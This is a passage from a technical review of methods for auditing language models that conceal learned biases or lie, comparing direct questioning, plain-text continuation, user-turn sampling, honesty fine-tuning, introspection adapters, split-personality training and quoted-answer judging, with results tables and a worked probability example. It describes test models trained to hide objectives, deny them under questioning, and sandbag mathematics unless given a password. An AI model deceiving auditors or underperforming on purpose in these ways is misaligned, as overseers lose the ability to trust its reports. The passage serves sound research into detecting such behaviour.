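| Second speaker, trained without examples related to reward hacking | 96.3% | 95.6% |
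| Second speaker, adapter off while reading the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The reviews often named the exact bias, and many mentioned the fictional Oxford study from the training documents. In some tests, the researchers switched on the second speaker in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, and it listed biases it had learned. The concealment training had therefore not removed the knowledge, even though user-turn sampling and raw text completion had revealed almost nothing in the same model after that training.

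It is less clear that the second speaker reports what the assistant was computing when it wrote the answer. In the last row of the table, the adapter stays off until the review begins, so the second speaker works from the assistant's original activations. In the most accurate version, the adapter is on throughout, so the model rereads the answer with altered parameters. The second speaker could do well by remembering the documents and recognising the biases in the text. Unmodified Llama has neither that knowledge nor the training in reviewing answers, so its 46.1% does not show how much each contributes.

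These percentages also come from a test in which half of the answers were biased. If only 1 in 100 were biased, about 17% of the flagged answers would actually be biased. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four introductory sentences. In tests on smaller models, the second speaker was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training covered them, possibly because a model may have no internal record that it made a number up.

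Wang and colleagues tried a similar idea at Anthropic without a separate adapter. They trained a model to answer honestly whenever the conversation contained a special "honest-only" label, hoping that this labelled speaker would share the assistant's knowledge but not its dishonesty. This worked no better than training the assistant itself to be honest. The labelled speaker still lied sometimes, and training it also made the ordinary assistant more honest. Training the assistant to lie at the same time, or giving the labelled speaker a distinctive style, did not separate the two. Since these deliberate attempts at separation failed, it is less surprising that concealment training sometimes spreads to the user's turn.

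The full comparison covered five situations in which Claude models give false answers. In two, an ordinary Claude model lies under pressure, for example when a question implies that the user wants to cause harm. The other three use test models. On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Training on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding the "honest-only" prompt raised it to 65%. Gains were smaller on the auditing-game model, which answered honestly 36% of the time with honesty training and 10% with prompting. But in an audit, one honest answer in several may be enough. Four answers sampled with an honesty prompt were about as likely to include an honest one as a single answer from the honesty-trained model was to be honest.

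### Asking the model to judge an answer

An auditor can also ask the model whether a particular answer is true, rather than asking about its goals. Casademunt and colleagues did this with the censored Qwen3 models, either by showing the model its own answer as though another model had written it, or by asking in the next message whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased.

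When the answer seemed to be someone else's, both models judged it well, nearly matching GPT-4.1-mini, the uncensored model that had supplied the reference facts. The follow-up question also worked on Qwen3-32B, but it produced more false alarms. It failed on Qwen3-VL-8B, where it drew confessions more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Casademunt and colleagues left out answers that were hard to label, so accuracy across all the models' answers would probably be lower.

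Wang and colleagues found the same difference with Claude. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a random false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one (0.5 is chance). When they quoted a conversation back to the model that had written it, the average AUROC was 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation worked less well. The test models had learned to lie in answer to certain questions, but not to defend their answers when those lies came up elsewhere.

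Quoting an answer, like non-assistant prompting, moves the question to a setting that the concealment training did not cover. But with quoting, the model still responds in the assistant's turn, so the auditor needs only an ordinary chat interface.

One of Wang and colleagues' test models, which solved mathematics problems well only when the input contained a password, allows a rough comparison between direct questions and user-turn sampling. The model answered problems without the password and then wrote the user's next message. The simulated user called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones. As a yes-or-no test, that is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.69. Asking the model whether a quoted solution contained false statements gave an AUROC of 0.87. Averaging over many simulated users might narrow the gap, but asking seems better for judging an answer the auditor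 already has.

Asking the model about itself works only on what it has asserted. Researchers writing for Anthropic note that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. If an answer about Liu Xiaobo omits his wife's house arrest, it contains no false statement for the model to find, but a plain-text continuation can include the missing fact.

A test may also fail because of the test model. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available test models that supposedly lie, and for most families found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. In either case, neither asking the assistant nor changing the speaker would reveal a hidden belief that the sky is blue.

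### Access, assumptions and failures

The table compares the methods. "Template control" means being able to decide where the turn markers go.

| Method | Access | What has to hold | Typical failures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ordinary chat | The model can describe its behaviour, and the assistant is honest | Denial after concealment training; false confessions | Strong for simple behaviours learned from examples, but admissions fall to 1–2% after effective concealment training |
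| Raw text completion | Template control | The model can describe the behaviour, and the next speaker would mention it | Invented secrets; openings that suggest the answer | Large gains on five censored models; 58.0% on AuditBench with generated prompts; almost nothing on the replicated auditing game |
| User-turn sampling | Template control | A user would know about the behaviour and bring it up | Short or irrelevant messages; sensitivity to wording | Very good on two kinds of planted secret; 53.2% on AuditBench with generated prompts; lower honesty scores than chat on censored models |
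| Self-report fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Honesty about simple mistakes extends to objectives | Cover stories; weaker obedience to the system prompt | F1 of 0.98, but on one model and only for objectives in the prompt |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, and many models trained from the same original | The model has a description that questions alone do not bring out | Invented behaviours | 59% on AuditBench |
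| Split personality training | Weights | The second speaker shares the assistant's knowledge but not its concealment | Kinds of fault missing from its training | 96.0% accuracy on one test model |
| Judging a quoted answer | Ordinary chat | The model judges quoted text more honestly than it answers | Omissions; answers that are hard to classify | Good on two censored models and five situations with Claude |

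An outside auditor with only a chat interface can use just two of these methods, a direct question and a quoted answer. A developer can use all of them, and the ones that need no new training are worth trying first.

### When the methods agree

Suppose the claim that the travel model favours Halden hotels appears in both its chat answers and its plain-text continuations. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both statements come from the same parameters and one mistake could produce both.

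In an invented example, non-assistant prompting and asking the model about itself each give a positive result for 50% of biased models and 10% of unbiased ones. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If 1 in 20 models is biased, one positive result raises the probability of bias from 5% to about 21%. If the methods' errors are independent, two positive results have a ratio of 5 × 5 = 25 and raise the probability to about 57%. If the methods instead tend to err on the same models, both might give positive results for 40% of biased models and 8% of unbiased ones. The ratio for two positive results is then 0.40 / 0.08 = 5, so the second result adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 21%.

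The two methods are likely to make the same mistakes for several reasons. Training documents about Halden could make the name more probable in every role, whether or not the model recommends the hotels. The original model may also confess easily, as Llama 3.3 70B does, and produce the same fictional secret when it continues a story. An auditor who has read a plain-text disclosure may then ask the assistant a leading question. The methods can also miss the same things, since both depend on k. If the model has no description of its behaviour, that gap can produce both a denial in chat and continuations that don't mention the behaviour.

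Self-report would add more if models had private access to their own workings. The evidence is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a 2025 study of such judgements, in which similarity between models largely explained a model's advantage in reporting on itself, but it still lists the self-prediction result as evidence of self-knowledge. Where a model has no private access, its self-report is another prediction about what an assistant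 of this kind does, as is a plain-text continuation.

Researchers sometimes rely on this overlap when they build their tests. Wang and colleagues cite text from assistant prefill and non-assistant prompting as evidence that the auditing-game model knows its hidden goal. This is a reasonable argument for treating the assistant's denials as lies. But if honesty training later makes the assistant confess, the confession is not an independent check on those earlier texts.

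An auditor can learn more when the methods disagree than when they agree, provided there is a reference model. Suppose Halden appears much more often in the audited model's plain text than in the reference model's, yet the audited model's chat denials of a preference are firmer. Leakage from training on hotel documents could explain the extra mentions but not, by itself, the firmer denials, so the combination points to concealment training.
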